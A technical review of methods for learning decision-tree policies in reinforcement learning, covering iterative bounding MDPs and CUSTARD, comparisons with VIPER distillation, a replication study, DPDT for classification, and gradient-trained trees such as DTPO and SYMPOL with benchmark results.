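An engineer who needs a tree that fits on a page can fix its size and use deductive synthesis to search for the highest return, but on large models the search usually stops before it can prove that no tree of that size does better. If the engineer needs a certain level of performance instead, dtControl 2+ε lets them set the permitted loss. Any tree the tool returns is guaranteed to stay within that loss, but it may be too large to read. For one agreement protocol, the tree had 435 nodes when its expected number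 of steps was allowed to exceed the optimum by at most 0.01.

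## Building the tree as part of the reinforcement learning problem

Ordinary reinforcement learning algorithms don't need the full model or the deterministic simulator that exact search depends on, but they normally produce a network or a table of values instead of a tree. Topin and colleagues get a tree from these algorithms by changing the task so that the agent also has to learn which tests to make. The changed task is an iterative bounding MDP (IBMDP), and any policy for it that meets three conditions is a decision tree for the original task.

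In an IBMDP, the agent chooses its actions based only on a lower and an upper bound for each feature of the state. At every step it can either test a feature, which tightens the bounds but incurs a small penalty, or act in the original task, which resets them.

### States, actions, transitions and rewards

The formal definition extends each part of the original MDP:

- A state is a pair (s, o). Here s is the state of the original task, and o holds a lower bound Lₖ and an upper bound Uₖ for each feature k. With n features, o contains 2n numbers. Each episode starts with the full range of every feature.
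- The actions are those of the original task plus information-gathering actions ⟨k, v⟩. Such an action tests feature k against the threshold t = Lₖ + v·(Uₖ − Lₖ). The fraction v can take p evenly spaced values between 0 and 1, so the agent has p·n tests to choose from.
- A test leaves s unchanged. If feature k is at most t, Uₖ falls to t. Otherwise, Lₖ rises to t. An original action changes s as it would in the original task and resets all bounds to the full range.
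- An original action earns its usual reward. A test earns a fixed amount ζ, which is usually slightly negative.

Because v is a fraction of the current interval, a few actions can produce increasingly fine thresholds. Suppose a position lies between 0 and 50 and p is 3. The first test can use a threshold of 12.5, 25 or 37.5. If that test shows that the position is at most 25, the next can use 6.25, 12.5 or 18.75. Topin and colleagues also describe a version in which v can be any number between 0 and 1.

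The IBMDP has two discount factors, γ_b for original actions and γ_w for tests. With γ_w = 1, tests do not discount later rewards. In the grid world with γ_b = 0.99, γ_w = 1 and random starting cells, the one-test tree has a return of 99.0025 + 100ζ, where the 100ζ comes from making one test before every action. The best tree without tests has a return of 49.75, so testing is worthwhile if the penalty for a test is less than about 0.49.

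The choice of γ_w can reverse this result. Kohler and colleagues apply a single factor of 0.99 to every step of their grid world, including tests. The one-test tree then returns about 48.8 even with ζ = 0, slightly less than "always right", so in their version ζ must be positive for the one-test tree to be the best policy.

The penalty applies to the tests an agent makes, not to the nodes in its tree. Among several optimal trees, it favors the one that needs the fewest tests per decision on average. A large subtree for states that the agent rarely visits adds almost nothing to the penalty, although a person would still have to read it.

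### A traversal of the grid world

Suppose the agent starts in the upper left cell, with p = 1 and ζ = −0.01. It follows the policy that tests x first, then goes right if x ≤ 1 and down otherwise.

| Step | True position (hidden) | Bounds on x | Bounds on y | Action | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.5, 1.5) | 0 to 2 | 0 to 2 | test x ≤ 1 | −0.01 |
| 2 | (0.5, 1.5) | 0 to 1 | 0 to 2 | right | 0 |
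| 3 | (1.5, 1.5) | 0 to 2 | 0 to 2 | test x ≤ 1 | −0.01 |
| 4 | (1.5, 1.5) | 1 to 2 | 0 to 2 | down | 0 |
| 5 | (1.5, 0.5) | 0 to 2 | 0 to 2 | test x ≤ 1 | −0.01 |
| 6 | (1.5, 0.5) | 1 to 2 | 0 to 2 | down | 1 |

The bounds correspond to a node in the tree, and the full ranges correspond to the root. Each test moves the agent down one level. After an original action, the agent returns to the root for the next state.

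### Turning a trained policy into a tree

A short recursive procedure extracts the tree:

1. Give the policy the full range of every feature and read off its action.
2. If this is an original action, create a leaf with that action.
3. If it is a test, create an inner node with that feature and threshold. Make two copies of the bounds, one with the upper bound lowered to the threshold and one with the lower bound raised to it.
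4. Give each copy to the policy and continue from step 2.

In the grid world, this takes three queries. The full range gives the test x ≤ 1, the range 0 to 1 for x gives "right", and the range 1 to 2 gives "down". The procedure needs no further experience and can run at any point in training. The resulting tree exactly represents what the agent has learned.

The procedure never ends if the policy keeps choosing tests along some branch. *Limits of Actor-Critic Algorithms for Decision Tree Policies Learning in IBMDPs* (Kohler, Akrour and Preux, 2023) prevents this by forcing an original action after a set number of consecutive tests. However, the bounds are not always enough to determine how many tests the agent has made. With p = 3, for example, one test at a quarter of the range can lead to the same bounds as two successive tests at the midpoint. The paper proves that the bounds always determine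 the number of tests if p + 1 is prime.

### Why the policy must ignore the true state

An agent that could see s would have no reason to run tests. It would take the best original action immediately, and its policy could be as complicated a function of the state as any other network's. The policy must therefore take only o as input. This matches how a tree works, because a node applies the same test to every state that reaches it.

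The 2023 paper adds two conditions. One is that the policy must not use memory, because a tree returns to its root after every action without a record of the previous path. In the grid world, an agent with memory would know it had just moved right from the left column, so it could go down without testing x again, which no tree can do.

The policy must also be deterministic, so that each node has one test or one action. This condition can lower the return. If the penalty for each test is 0.01 and γ_w is 1, the one-test tree has a return of about 98.00 after penalties. An agent that chooses at random between right and down needs no tests and has a return of about 98.27. An algorithm that allows random choices may therefore select a policy that isn't a tree of the required kind.

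### CUSTARD and its changed value target

The training method, CUSTARD ("Constrain Underlying Solution to a Tree; Apply RL to Domain"), modifies existing algorithms because hiding the state breaks their usual way of learning values. Q-learning moves its estimate for an action towards a target, the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next observation. But after an original action in an IBMDP, the next observation is always the same full set of ranges.

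Suppose the agent is in the upper left cell and has just learned that x ≤ 1. Going right brings it closer to the goal and going left runs into the wall, but both moves earn a reward of 0 and are followed by the same observation. The usual target is therefore the same for both.

Topin and colleagues solve this by splitting the work between two imaginary agents. A tree agent chooses the tests and decides when to stop. A leaf agent then chooses an action in the original problem, based on the bounds at that point. A whole traversal of the tree counts as one step for the leaf agent, so the value of its action depends on the next leaf rather than the root. Each traversal is a separate episode for the tree agent and ends with a reward equal to the leaf agent's estimate. The leaf agent plays the same role as the agent in U-Tree, and the tree agent replaces U-Tree's statistical rule for splitting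 leaves.

The two agents never choose between the same actions, so a single Q-function can serve both, with two targets:

original action: r + γ_b · max Q(ℓ′, a′), over the original actions a′

test: ζ + γ_w · max Q(o′, a′), over all actions a′

Here ℓ′ is the set of bounds at the next leaf where the agent takes an original action, and o′ is the set of bounds immediately after the test. In the example, going right leads to the leaf for x > 1, while going left leads back to the leaf for x ≤ 1. The targets differ once the two leaves have different values.

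Finding ℓ′ takes extra work, because the program has to simulate the next traversal by querying the Q-function repeatedly. This roughly doubles the computing time. Topin and colleagues therefore add a second function, the omniscient Q-function Qₒ, which receives the true state as well as the bounds. The target for both functions becomes

r + γ · Qₒ(s′, o′, a*), where a* = argmaxₐ Q(o′, a)

After a test, r is ζ and γ is γ_w. After an original action, r is the task's reward and γ is γ_b. The ordinary Q-function still determines every action using only the bounds, so the extraction procedure still works. Qₒ only supplies values during training, and the user can discard it afterwards.

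Topin and colleagues present Qₒ as a way to save computation and to pass rewards up the tree faster. It also helps distinguish between actions, as the grid world shows. Under the one-test tree, the upper right cell and the goal share a leaf. From the upper right cell, going down reaches the goal and going right hits the wall, but both lead to the same next leaf with no immediate reward. A target based only on that leaf is therefore the same for both actions, while a target based on Qₒ can differ because Qₒ depends on the agent's cell.

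The same change works for methods that train a policy network with a critic, a second network that estimates values. The policy network receives only the bounds, and the critic receives everything. Roboticists had already given critics extra information in this way, a connection that Kohler and colleagues drew in 2023. In their 2026 paper, they also correct two papers that described IBMDPs as requiring a known model. The method learns from ordinary interaction, but the user must choose a range for each feature, the number of thresholds and the penalty for each test.

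### The comparison with VIPER

Topin and colleagues applied CUSTARD to three algorithms. Two use neural networks: a form of deep Q-learning (DQN) and proximal policy optimization (PPO), which trains a policy network with a critic. The third, model-free episodic control (MFEC), instead estimates Q-values from similar past experiences. They compared these to VIPER, run once with a DQN expert and once with an exact expert computed by backward induction, a planning method.

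They used three environments:

- In CartPole, the pole-balancing task, the agent earns 1 per step for up to 200 steps. All trees had a maximum depth of 2.
- PrereqWorld is a simplified production task. The agent makes items, some of which use up others, until it has made the goal item. Each state lists which items are present, and every action costs 1 except the one that makes the goal item. The main test had seven items.
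- In PotholeWorld, the agent drives 50 units along a road with three lanes and sees only its position. It earns 1 per unit in lanes 2 and 3 and 0.9 in lane 1. Lanes 2 and 3 have potholes that cost 5 each, and each action moves the agent forward by a random distance between 0.5 and 1.

The table gives averages over 50 trials. The best possible rewards are 200, −4 and 50.

| Method | CartPole reward | PrereqWorld reward | PrereqWorld depth | PotholeWorld reward | PotholeWorld depth |
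|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VIPER, DQN expert | 200.00 | −4.00 | 5.70 | 46.30 | 6.00 |
| VIPER, exact expert | 200.00 | −4.00 | 6.00 | 46.31 | 9.18 |
| CUSTARD, DQN | 198.72 | −4.08 | 4.28 | 46.92 | 5.36 |
| CUSTARD, PPO | 199.32 | −4.04 | 4.16 | 45.39 | 1.04 |
| CUSTARD, MFEC | 200.00 | −4.00 | 3.92 | 49.18 | 9.74 |

Direct learning showed no advantage on CartPole. Both versions of VIPER scored perfectly in every trial, while the two CUSTARD variants with neural networks sometimes did not.

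In PrereqWorld, CUSTARD's trees were about four levels deep and VIPER's about six, with nearly equal rewards. Topin and colleagues then varied the number of items, using MFEC and the exact expert. With four or more items, CUSTARD's trees were shallower and had fewer nodes than VIPER's, and the difference grew with the number of items. They explain that an unrestricted expert can become more complex in a larger task, and VIPER then copies that complexity.

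The expert's arbitrary choices may explain part of the difference. With seven items, the goal item needs items 1 and 2, item 1 needs item 5, and item 2 needs item 4. An agent that starts with nothing can make these four items in six equally good orders. Topin and colleagues had the exact expert break such ties at random. An expert that always finished item 1 before starting on item 2 would be easier to copy, but they did not test one. A tree for that fixed order needs only four tests and a depth of 3, so CUSTARD's trees were usually a level deeper than necessary too.

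The PotholeWorld results do not show that direct learning gives smaller trees. The best-scoring variant, MFEC, earned more reward than either version of VIPER but produced deeper trees. The PPO variant's trees had only about one test, but they scored little more than the 45 earned by always choosing lane 1, which requires no tests.

The listed potholes are always more than one unit apart, so either lane 2 or lane 3 is safe at every step. The safe lane changes 17 times along the road, so a tree with 17 tests and a depth of 5 can avoid every pothole. Some of its thresholds have to be very precise, since one lane change must happen within a stretch of 0.06 units. This may explain why MFEC's trees, whose tests could each use only ten thresholds, were so deep.

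The exact expert earns the optimal reward, and the trees fitted to it were deep enough to represent a perfect policy. So the 3.7 points that VIPER lost with this expert must come from how it fitted the trees, not from an imitation gap caused by their size. A two-test tree that uses lane 3 between positions 4.53 and 16.45 and lane 1 elsewhere would earn about 46.2, almost as much as VIPER's much deeper trees.

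### The test at a fixed depth

The clearest evidence of an imitation gap comes from a second experiment in PotholeWorld, in which Topin and colleagues limited tree depth. For CUSTARD, they did this by removing the information-gathering actions once the agent had made the allowed number of tests. They ran 50 trials for each method and depth, again with MFEC and the exact expert. CUSTARD's trees consistently earned more reward than VIPER's.

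A small tree cannot follow all the changes of the safe lane, so it needs lane 1 for the stretches it cannot handle. An optimal expert never uses lane 1, because one of the other lanes is always safe and gives a higher reward. CART can only put actions from its training data in the leaves, so a tree trained on the expert's actions cannot use lane 1 either. With no tests allowed, the best tree learned directly always chooses lane 1 and gets a reward of 45. A tree copied from the expert has to choose lane 2 or lane 3 for the whole road. Even in lane 3, which has fewer potholes, it hits at least 14 of them and ends with a reward of −20 or less.

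VIPER's weights cannot solve this problem either, since they do not change the expert's actions. Pruning a larger optimal tree would not help, because Topin and colleagues designed the environment so that the best small tree is not a pruned version of the best large one.

### What developers can show with their own environments

Topin and colleagues created PotholeWorld for this paper, and two of them had introduced PrereqWorld in an earlier one. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a guide to running experiments, describes a "designer's curse", the bias that arises because developers spend months tuning their own method and finding tasks that suit it but rarely give competing methods the same attention. Topin and colleagues tried several network sizes, discount factors, thresholds and test penalties for CUSTARD. For VIPER, they followed its published guidelines and report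 that higher values gave similar trees. They also made the exact expert in PotholeWorld easier to copy by having it avoid needless lane changes.

The methods also received very different amounts of training. In CartPole, the DQN variant of CUSTARD trained for a million episodes, while VIPER's DQN expert trained for 100,000 steps. Fitting VIPER's trees then took at most 300 rounds of ten episodes each. In PrereqWorld, MFEC used 2,000 episodes per state, or 256,000 episodes for a task with 128 states. The results therefore do not show which method would produce better trees from the same amount of experience.

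The study's number of trials is a strength. Jordan, White and colleagues (2024) note in *Position* that highly cited papers often use only one, three or five runs per algorithm and environment. More trials make an average more reliable, but they cannot correct for the choice of environment. To guard against the designer's curse, the 2023 guide recommends environments where earlier work has shown that the competing method does well. CartPole, a common test for tree policies, comes closest to meeting this recommendation, and a later attempt to reproduce CUSTARD's results there failed.

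Purpose-built environments are better for finding out why a method fails. Jordan and colleagues argue that benchmarks can show that an algorithm worked well but not why, and they recommend controlled experiments to find the reason. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* adds that it is hard to prove that a competing method fails, because it might succeed with other settings. The fixed-depth test largely avoids this objection. If the expert never takes lane 1, VIPER can't put it in a leaf under any settings, so the failure follows from the structure of the task.

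The experiment cannot show how common such tasks are. According to the guide, experts in a field have to judge whether a failure found in an artificial environment applies to their own problems. Here, they would look for a cautious action that a small tree needs but a precise controller never does. In the slippery maze, a small tree likewise did best by avoiding an area that the optimal policy could handle.

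Even where such a gap exists, the changed task may be too hard to learn. Three of CUSTARD's four developers returned to distillation a year later, in a study of tasks with several agents. In that study, *MAVIPER*, Milani, Zhang and colleagues (2022) extended VIPER instead of the IBMDP, arguing that redefining the MDP makes learning more complex.

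## A replication, and why direct reinforcement learning of trees often fails

For their 2026 paper, Kohler and colleagues repeated the CartPole part of CUSTARD's comparison with VIPER. Every method in the original averaged at least 198 out of 200, but in the replication the directly learned trees were often useless, while those learned by imitation were reliably good. To find the cause, they studied the four-cell grid world, where they could calculate the best tree.

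### The CartPole replication

Kohler and colleagues could not find out how the original experiment had limited trees to a depth of 2, or which activation functions and DQN implementation it had used. They therefore tried 12 variants of the changed task. Each variant had two or three thresholds per feature, a reward of −0.01 or +0.01 for each test, and one of three rules for depth: end the episode after too many tests in a row, give a reward of −1 for each excess test, or set no limit. They trained four settings of DQN and two of PPO on every variant, with 20 random seeds for each combination.

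| | Modified DQN | Modified PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score in the original | 198.72 | 199.32 |
| Best mean score in the replication | 53 | 139 |
| Best mean with the original thresholds and test penalty | 24 | 119 |
| Best single tree in the replication | 160 | 175 |

For comparison, they trained ordinary neural networks on CartPole and used DAgger and VIPER to distill them into trees, again with a maximum depth of 2. A typical distilled tree scored 185, and the best VIPER tree scored 200.

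The averages are low because they mix good trees with useless ones. The most frequent directly learned trees either repeat one action forever or repeat one test forever. Across seeds, most imitated trees test how fast the pole is rotating and differ only in the threshold at the root. The best tree from modified PPO is almost identical to a typical imitated one, with a threshold of 0 instead of 0.01, so the method can find a good tree, but not consistently. Even the best of 20 runs does slightly worse than the typical imitated tree.

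The replication differs from the original in several ways, most of which affect DQN. Topin and colleagues trained their own implementation of a DQN variant for a million episodes, each of up to 200 moves plus tests. Kohler and colleagues trained a standard library version for a million steps, which is far less experience. Their DQN also struggled on ordinary CartPole, so its score of 53 is weak evidence about the difficulty of learning trees.

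The evidence from PPO is stronger. The replication used a later version of the same software library and trained for 4 million steps, compared with at most 3.2 million in the original. When given the true state, PPO learned to balance the pole perfectly within a few thousand steps.

The replication left out MFEC, the variant of CUSTARD that scored 200 in every original trial. In their fixed-depth experiment, Topin and colleagues also blocked further tests once the agent had reached the depth limit, which the replication never did. Kohler and colleagues considered blocking tests but rejected it because their definition of an MDP makes every action available in every state. Blocking would at least have ruled out the trees that test forever.

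### Trees as memoryless policies

Kohler and colleagues trace the failure to the rule that the policy may use only the bounds on each feature, not the true state. This makes the task a partially observable MDP (POMDP), in which different states can produce the same observation. In the grid world, the upper right cell and the goal produce the same observation when the only known bound is that x is above 1.

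An agent in a POMDP normally makes up for missing information by remembering what it has seen and done. A tree has no memory and takes one fixed action in each leaf, so learning a tree this way means finding a good deterministic memoryless policy for a POMDP. Researchers had studied this problem since the 1990s.

Michael Littman showed in 1994 that finding the best such policy is NP-hard, even when all transitions and rewards are known. The number of possible policies is the number of actions raised to the power of the number of observations. With the tests x ≤ 1 and y ≤ 1, the grid world has six actions and nine possible sets of bounds, so there are 6⁹ policies, or about 10 million. A computer can check all of these, so NP-hardness doesn't explain why learning fails on this task, though it does explain why no method is fast on every large task.

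### Why the best tree is unstable during learning

The grid world shows what goes wrong. With a test reward of 0.5, random starting cells and the discount factor of 0.99 that Kohler and colleagues apply to every step, including tests, the returns are:

| Policy | Return |
|---|---|
| Test x, then go right or down | 73.9 |
| Test x, and in the left column also test y | 73.7 |
| Test forever | 50 |
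| Always go right | 49.75 |
| Go right or down at random, without testing | 98.3 |

The first figure comes from an agent that alternates between testing and acting. In the goal, its rewards alternate between 0.5 and 1, starting with 0.5, for a discounted return of (0.5 + 0.99) / (1 − 0.99²) = 74.87. Starting in one of the other cells delays these rewards and lowers the average to 73.9.

The random policy again does best. Satinder Singh, Tommi Jaakkola and Michael Jordan showed in 1994 that random choices can help a memoryless agent. This is a problem for policy-gradient methods, which search among random policies. Turning the random policy into a tree means fixing its choice to "always right" or "always down", which halves the return.

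Methods that learn values, such as Q-learning, have a different problem because they improve a policy by switching to whichever action has the higher estimated value. Such a switch never makes the policy worse in an ordinary MDP with exact values, but it can when states are hidden. The table shows this for the one-test tree by comparing two options: following the tree, and going right once without a test before following the tree.

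| Starting cell | Follow the tree | Skip the first test and go right |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | 74.87 | 75.13 |
| Lower left | 73.88 | 74.13 |
| Upper left | 72.91 | 73.15 |
| Upper right | 73.88 | 73.15 |

Before testing, the agent cannot tell these cells apart, so a learner has to average over them. An agent that follows the tree soon reaches the goal and stays there. Most of its experience therefore comes from the goal, where skipping the test looks better, so the learner tends to drop the test. But an agent that always goes right gets stuck in the upper right corner whenever it starts in the upper row, and the return falls to 49.75. The estimates then change again because the agent spends much of its time in that corner. Each change to the policy changes which states an observation comes from, and so what the earlier estimates mean.

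The strength of this effect depends on the settings. In some of their experiments, Topin and colleagues did not discount tests and gave each one a penalty of 0.01. Then skipping the test in the goal would gain only 0.01 instead of about 0.25, while skipping it in the upper right cell would lose 0.98. The grid-world experiments did not use these settings, so they may make the original formulation look harder than it is.

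### How often the learners succeed

Kohler and colleagues first tried 100 test rewards between 0 and 1, a range in which the one-test tree is always the best deterministic policy. They trained each algorithm 100 times per reward. The most common result was a tree with no tests. At a test reward of 0.5, Q-learning returned such a tree in nearly all 100 runs.

They then fixed the test reward at 0.5 and compared three tasks: the ordinary grid world, the version with added tests and a visible state, and the same version with the state hidden. They ran each algorithm ten times with every combination of settings from a long list, for a million steps per run. Q-learning found the best policy in about 50 percent of runs on the first two tasks and in 3 percent on the third. The second and third tasks have the same actions and rewards, so the added tests cannot explain the difference between them.

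These rates average over good and bad settings. In the tie-breaking experiment, Q-learning consistently solved the ordinary grid world with a single reasonable setting, so a rate of 50 percent means that many of the settings were poor. The 3 percent rate shows that few settings work when the state is hidden, but a carefully tuned learner could succeed more often.

Direct reinforcement learning of a tree is more likely to succeed with asymmetric training, in which the learner sees the true state but the final policy does not. Asymmetric Q-learning is CUSTARD's version of DQN with tables in place of networks. The agent chooses actions using a table Q, which depends only on the bounds. A second table, U, covers the full state. It serves as the omniscient Q-function and provides the target for updating both tables. But Q still averages over the states the agent visits, so the best tree can remain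 unstable.

In the grid world, the asymmetric versions of Q-learning and Sarsa, a closely related algorithm, found the one-test tree more often than the ordinary versions. With its best settings, each found it in all ten runs. The task is therefore learnable, but finding those settings meant trying 768 combinations for each algorithm, or 7.68 billion training steps, for a tree with one test in a world of four cells. The settings are also little help in choosing settings for other tasks. The best version of Q-learning updated U ten times faster than Q, while the best version of Sarsa updated U 20 times more slowly than Q.

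In 2025, Gaspard Lambrechts, Damien Ernst and Aditya Mahajan proved that some asymmetric algorithms should learn better memoryless policies. Kohler and colleagues say these algorithms need hard-to-obtain estimates of how often each hidden state lies behind each observation, and left testing the algorithms to future work.

### Classification as a control case

If hidden states cause the failure, the same method should work on a task where hidden states don't cause problems. Classification is such a task, because the agent labels one row of a table at a time and the next row is random regardless of its answer.

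The bounds still hide which data point the agent has been given, but the probability of each point within those bounds never changes. Suppose the four cells of the grid are now four data points. An agent that knows only that x is above 1 is always equally likely to have either of the two points on the right. In the original grid world, that probability depends on the tree, because one tree leads the agent to the goal and another leaves it stuck in the corner.

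In *Limits of Actor-Critic Algorithms for Decision Tree Policies Learning in IBMDPs*, Kohler and colleagues used this property to turn tree building for classification into an ordinary MDP. The states of this MDP are the bounds. Assigning a label earns the average reward over all rows within the bounds, and a test leads to one of two narrower sets of bounds, each with probability equal to the share of rows on that side. They proved that an optimal policy for this MDP is as good as the best tree in the original formulation. They left open whether any algorithm is guaranteed to find the best tree for tasks with real dynamics.

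The 2026 paper tests this on four points with two labels, which a tree with one test can separate. Kohler and colleagues tried 200 test rewards between 0 and 1, and Q-learning, Sarsa and a policy-gradient method all consistently found the best tree. This supports their diagnosis, although classification is also easier because a wrong label loses one reward, whereas a wrong move in the grid world can trap the agent for the rest of the episode.

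An earlier experiment on slightly larger tasks had less favorable results. In *Optimal Interpretability-Performance Trade-off of Classification Trees with Black-Box Reinforcement Learning*, Kohler, Akrour and Preux (2023) generated five tasks, each with 16 points that a tree of depth 2 can classify perfectly. Neither the DQN nor the PPO version of CUSTARD consistently found such a tree. A version that stored the policy and values in tables and computed exact updates found one every time, even though it still worked with hidden states. Replacing the policy table with a network made it converge to worse trees, and replacing the value table with a network made it fail in many runs.

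In these tasks, then, approximation by neural networks caused the failure, not partial observability. Yet even on fully observable versions of the same 16-point tasks, Kohler and colleagues could not get Q-learning or Sarsa to find the best tree, while policy iteration, a planning method that uses the full model, found it consistently. The success on four points therefore shows that the method can work without hidden dynamics, but not that it works well on larger classification tasks.

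### Building classification trees by dynamic programming

Since the data in a classification task are fully known, a planning algorithm can replace trial and error. *Breiman meets Bellman* (Kohler, Akrour and Preux, 2023; published at a data-mining conference in 2025) introduced such a method, called dynamic programming decision trees (DPDT). Each state in its MDP consists of a set of rows and the current depth of the tree. The agent can either assign one label to the whole set, with a penalty equal to the share of rows mislabeled, or split the set with a test, with a fixed penalty α. After a split, it moves to one of the two subsets with a probability equal to that subset's share of the rows. The expected total penalty is therefore the tree's error rate plus α times the average number of tests per row.

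DPDT works backwards from the deepest sets to the full table and, for each set, picks the action that minimizes the training objective. Considering every possible test would produce too many sets, so DPDT runs CART on the current set and considers only the tests in CART's tree, including those below the root. On the XOR problem, CART's first test is useless, but its tests one level down are the right ones. DPDT also tries these at the root and finds the perfect tree. Its candidates always include CART's choices, so its objective value on the training data is never higher than CART's.

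Kohler and colleagues compared trees of depth 3 on 16 data sets. The table gives the training accuracy for three of the data sets.

| Data set | CART | DPDT | Proven optimum | CUSTARD (DQN) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | .933 | .980 | .983 | .496 |
| Bean | .777 | .853 | .871 | .182 |
| Segment | .574 | .879 | .887 | .137 |

On the segment data, DPDT evaluated about 16,000 splits and the exact solver about 2 million. CUSTARD, which learns from one row at a time, did worse than CART on all 16 data sets. DPDT and CUSTARD both treat tree building as an MDP. This approach works well when a planner can solve the MDP, but poorly when a deep network has to learn the solution from samples, even without hidden dynamics.

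DPDT could also replace CART in distillation, because each round of DAgger is a classification task and hidden states cannot interfere with fitting the tree. However, Kohler and colleagues tested DPDT only on ordinary prediction tasks, and its advantage may be limited to small trees. For trees of depth 10 on a data set with 5 million rows, DPDT reached 91.30 percent accuracy on new data and CART reached 91.29 percent.

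### The advice to prefer imitation

Kohler and colleagues conclude that trying to overcome partial observability "seems like a bad research direction". They recommend either imitation or using gradient descent to adjust the tests and actions in a tree with a fixed structure. They add that users of iterative bounding MDPs also have to choose the candidate tests and the test reward, and have no clear way to find values that give the balance they want between tree size and performance.

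This advice is sound for someone who needs a small tree for a task like CartPole, where imitation consistently gave better trees. But a good tree with one or two tests can copy a CartPole expert well, so CartPole has little or no imitation gap. The advice is weaker for tasks where imitation often fails to find the best small tree, such as PotholeWorld, which the replication left out, or the grid world when the expert breaks ties by action number.

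The failure is also specific to one way of learning trees directly, iterative bounding MDPs, where the policy observes only bounds because the tests are part of the agent's behaviour. Exact search, evolutionary search and gradient methods for fixed-structure trees evaluate or adjust a whole tree that receives the true state, so they do not have to learn values for observations whose meaning keeps changing. These methods have other difficulties, but the results from CartPole and a four-cell grid are not evidence against them.

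## Benchmarks of gradient-trained trees against distilled trees

DTPO (Vos and Verwer) and SYMPOL (Marton and colleagues) use policy gradients to train ordinary axis-aligned trees on reward. In Vos and Verwer's benchmark, DTPO had a higher average return than VIPER on 7 of 17 tasks and a lower one on the other 10. SYMPOL clearly beat distilled trees on 5 of 10 tasks and was roughly level with them on the rest. Several of the largest differences are due more to the expert, or to how the researchers copied it, than to distillation in general.

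### DTPO: a new tree in every round

DTPO follows PPO but uses a tree as the policy. A neural network still serves as the critic, and its estimates give the advantage of each action taken, which is how much better the action turned out than the critic expected in that state. Training works as follows:

1. The tree starts as a single leaf that gives every action the same probability.
2. The agent follows the current tree for 10,000 steps, drawing each action at random from the probabilities in the leaf it reaches.
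3. DTPO computes the advantage Â of every action taken.
4. For every visited state, it computes target probabilities that favor an action with a positive advantage and disfavor one with a negative advantage.
5. It fits a new regression tree to these targets with greedy splits. The new tree replaces the old one only if it improves the policy-gradient objective on the batch.
6. Every ten rounds, DTPO makes a deterministic copy, in which each leaf takes its most probable action, and measures the copy's return. After 1,500 rounds it returns the best copy.

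The target for a state s is

target(s) = softmax( log π(s) + η · g )

Here π(s) is the list of current action probabilities, η is the learning rate, and softmax turns a list of scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The gradient g is Â · (1 − π) for the action taken and −Â · π for every other action.

Suppose that a cart can go left or right, each with probability 0.5, and that η is 1. If the agent went left with an advantage of 1, the target for "left" rises to 0.73; with an advantage of −1, it falls to 0.27. A single leaf can only store the average of such targets. If going left tends to help when the pole rotates one way and hurt when it rotates the other way, a split on the rotation separates high targets from low ones. In an illustration by Vos and Verwer, the tree tests whether the angular velocity is at most 0.01 and gives "left" a probability of 0.60 on one side and 0.42 on the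 other. The deterministic copy then goes left where the probability is 0.60 and right where it is 0.42.

Each round of DTPO is in effect a small distillation, with a slightly improved version of the tree as the expert. The batch contains only states that the current tree visits, so DTPO does not use leaves for states that only a stronger policy would reach, which VIPER did on the 12-by-12 lake.

Because DTPO refits the whole tree, each new tree reflects only the latest batch, which must be large enough to reproduce the useful parts of the old tree. A neural network retains earlier learning in its weights, so PPO could update its network after every 512 steps in the same study. DTPO also optimizes a stochastic tree but returns a deterministic one. Testing the deterministic copies guards against a bad conversion, although the gradient never acts on them directly.

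### SYMPOL: one tree with gradients passed through the rounding

SYMPOL starts with a full tree of depth 7, which has 127 tests and 128 leaves. Every inner node stores a score and a threshold for each feature. When the agent acts, the node uses only the feature with the highest score and computes

test(x) = round( 1 / (1 + e^−(x − τ)) )

where x is the feature's value and τ the threshold. The result is 1 if x lies above the threshold and 0 if it lies below, so the policy is an ordinary tree throughout training.

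Rounding has no useful gradient, so SYMPOL uses a straight-through estimator, which rounds when the agent acts but ignores the rounding when computing gradients. For example, for the grid world's test x ≤ 1 and a cell at x = 0.5, the unrounded formula gives 0.38 and has a slope of about 0.24, so training can adjust the threshold. This gradient comes from a smooth version of the test, and following it does not always improve the hard tree.

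The choice of feature works the same way, but the gradient is less informative there. Marton's thesis explains that, at best, it shows whether the current feature suits the node, not which feature is next best, so SYMPOL has to find good features partly by trial and error. To make switching easier, Marton and colleagues apply weight decay, a steady pull towards zero, to the feature scores and leaf values. This keeps the scores close together, so another feature can overtake the current one. They do not apply it to the thresholds because a large threshold does not indicate a problem.

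SYMPOL repeatedly doubles the number of steps it collects between updates, up to 128 times the starting value, to keep changes near the root from destabilizing the tree. The batch size for each gradient grows at the same rate, so the tree can change quickly early in training and is more stable later.

The critic is a separate neural network, which the user can discard after training. In an ablation study, Marton and colleagues removed one component at a time and averaged the scores over five control tasks, on a scale where the best version gets about 1:

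| Version | Normalized score |
|---|---|
| Full SYMPOL | .988 |
| No weight decay | .865 |
| Fixed number of steps between updates | .598 |
| Fixed batch size | .372 |
| Same architecture for policy and critic | .080 |

The neural critic matters most, which is consistent with the early experiments, where value trees grew too large. Trees that are small enough to read as policies usually can't estimate values accurately.

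After training, SYMPOL removes tests whose outcome is already certain, such as x ≤ 0.6 below a branch where x ≤ 0.5 holds. On the control tasks, an average of 50.5 of the 255 nodes remained.

### DTPO against VIPER on 17 tasks

Vos and Verwer compared DTPO with VIPER on four control tasks and on the 13 MDPs from their earlier work on OMDT. They made 3D navigation easier by cutting the chance that the robot disappears to a fifth, because no learner had found a good policy for the original version. Trees from both methods could have up to 16 leaves. VIPER copied a DQN trained for 10 million steps and used about 4.7 million more steps to fit its trees, while DTPO used about 15 million steps in total. The table shows undiscounted, unnormalized returns averaged over three training runs.

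| Task | VIPER | DTPO | DQN | PPO network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | −87.2 | −85.4 | −65.8 | −79.2 |
| CartPole, 500 steps | 367 | 494 | 306 | 493 |
| CartPole swing-up | 444 | 414 | 599 | 517 |
| Pendulum, two actions | −207 | −628 | −154 | −149 |
| Blackjack | −23.0 | −25.3 | −22.5 | −24.6 |
| Frozen lake, 4 by 4 | .74 | .73 | .74 | .54 |
| Frozen lake, 8 by 8 | .85 | .42 | .84 | .82 |
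| Frozen lake, 12 by 12 | .62 | .15 | .64 | .01 |
| Inventory management | 9,659 | 8,606 | 9,658 | 10,153 |
| 3D navigation, easier | 0 | 49.3 | 0 | 53.2 |
| Computer network 1 | 1,709 | 1,610 | 1,708 | 1,676 |
| Computer network 2 | 1,727 | 1,678 | 1,727 | 1,784 |
| Tree-shaped network | 4,843 | 5,412 | 4,840 | 5,506 |
| Tic-tac-toe | .67 | .86 | .98 | .97 |
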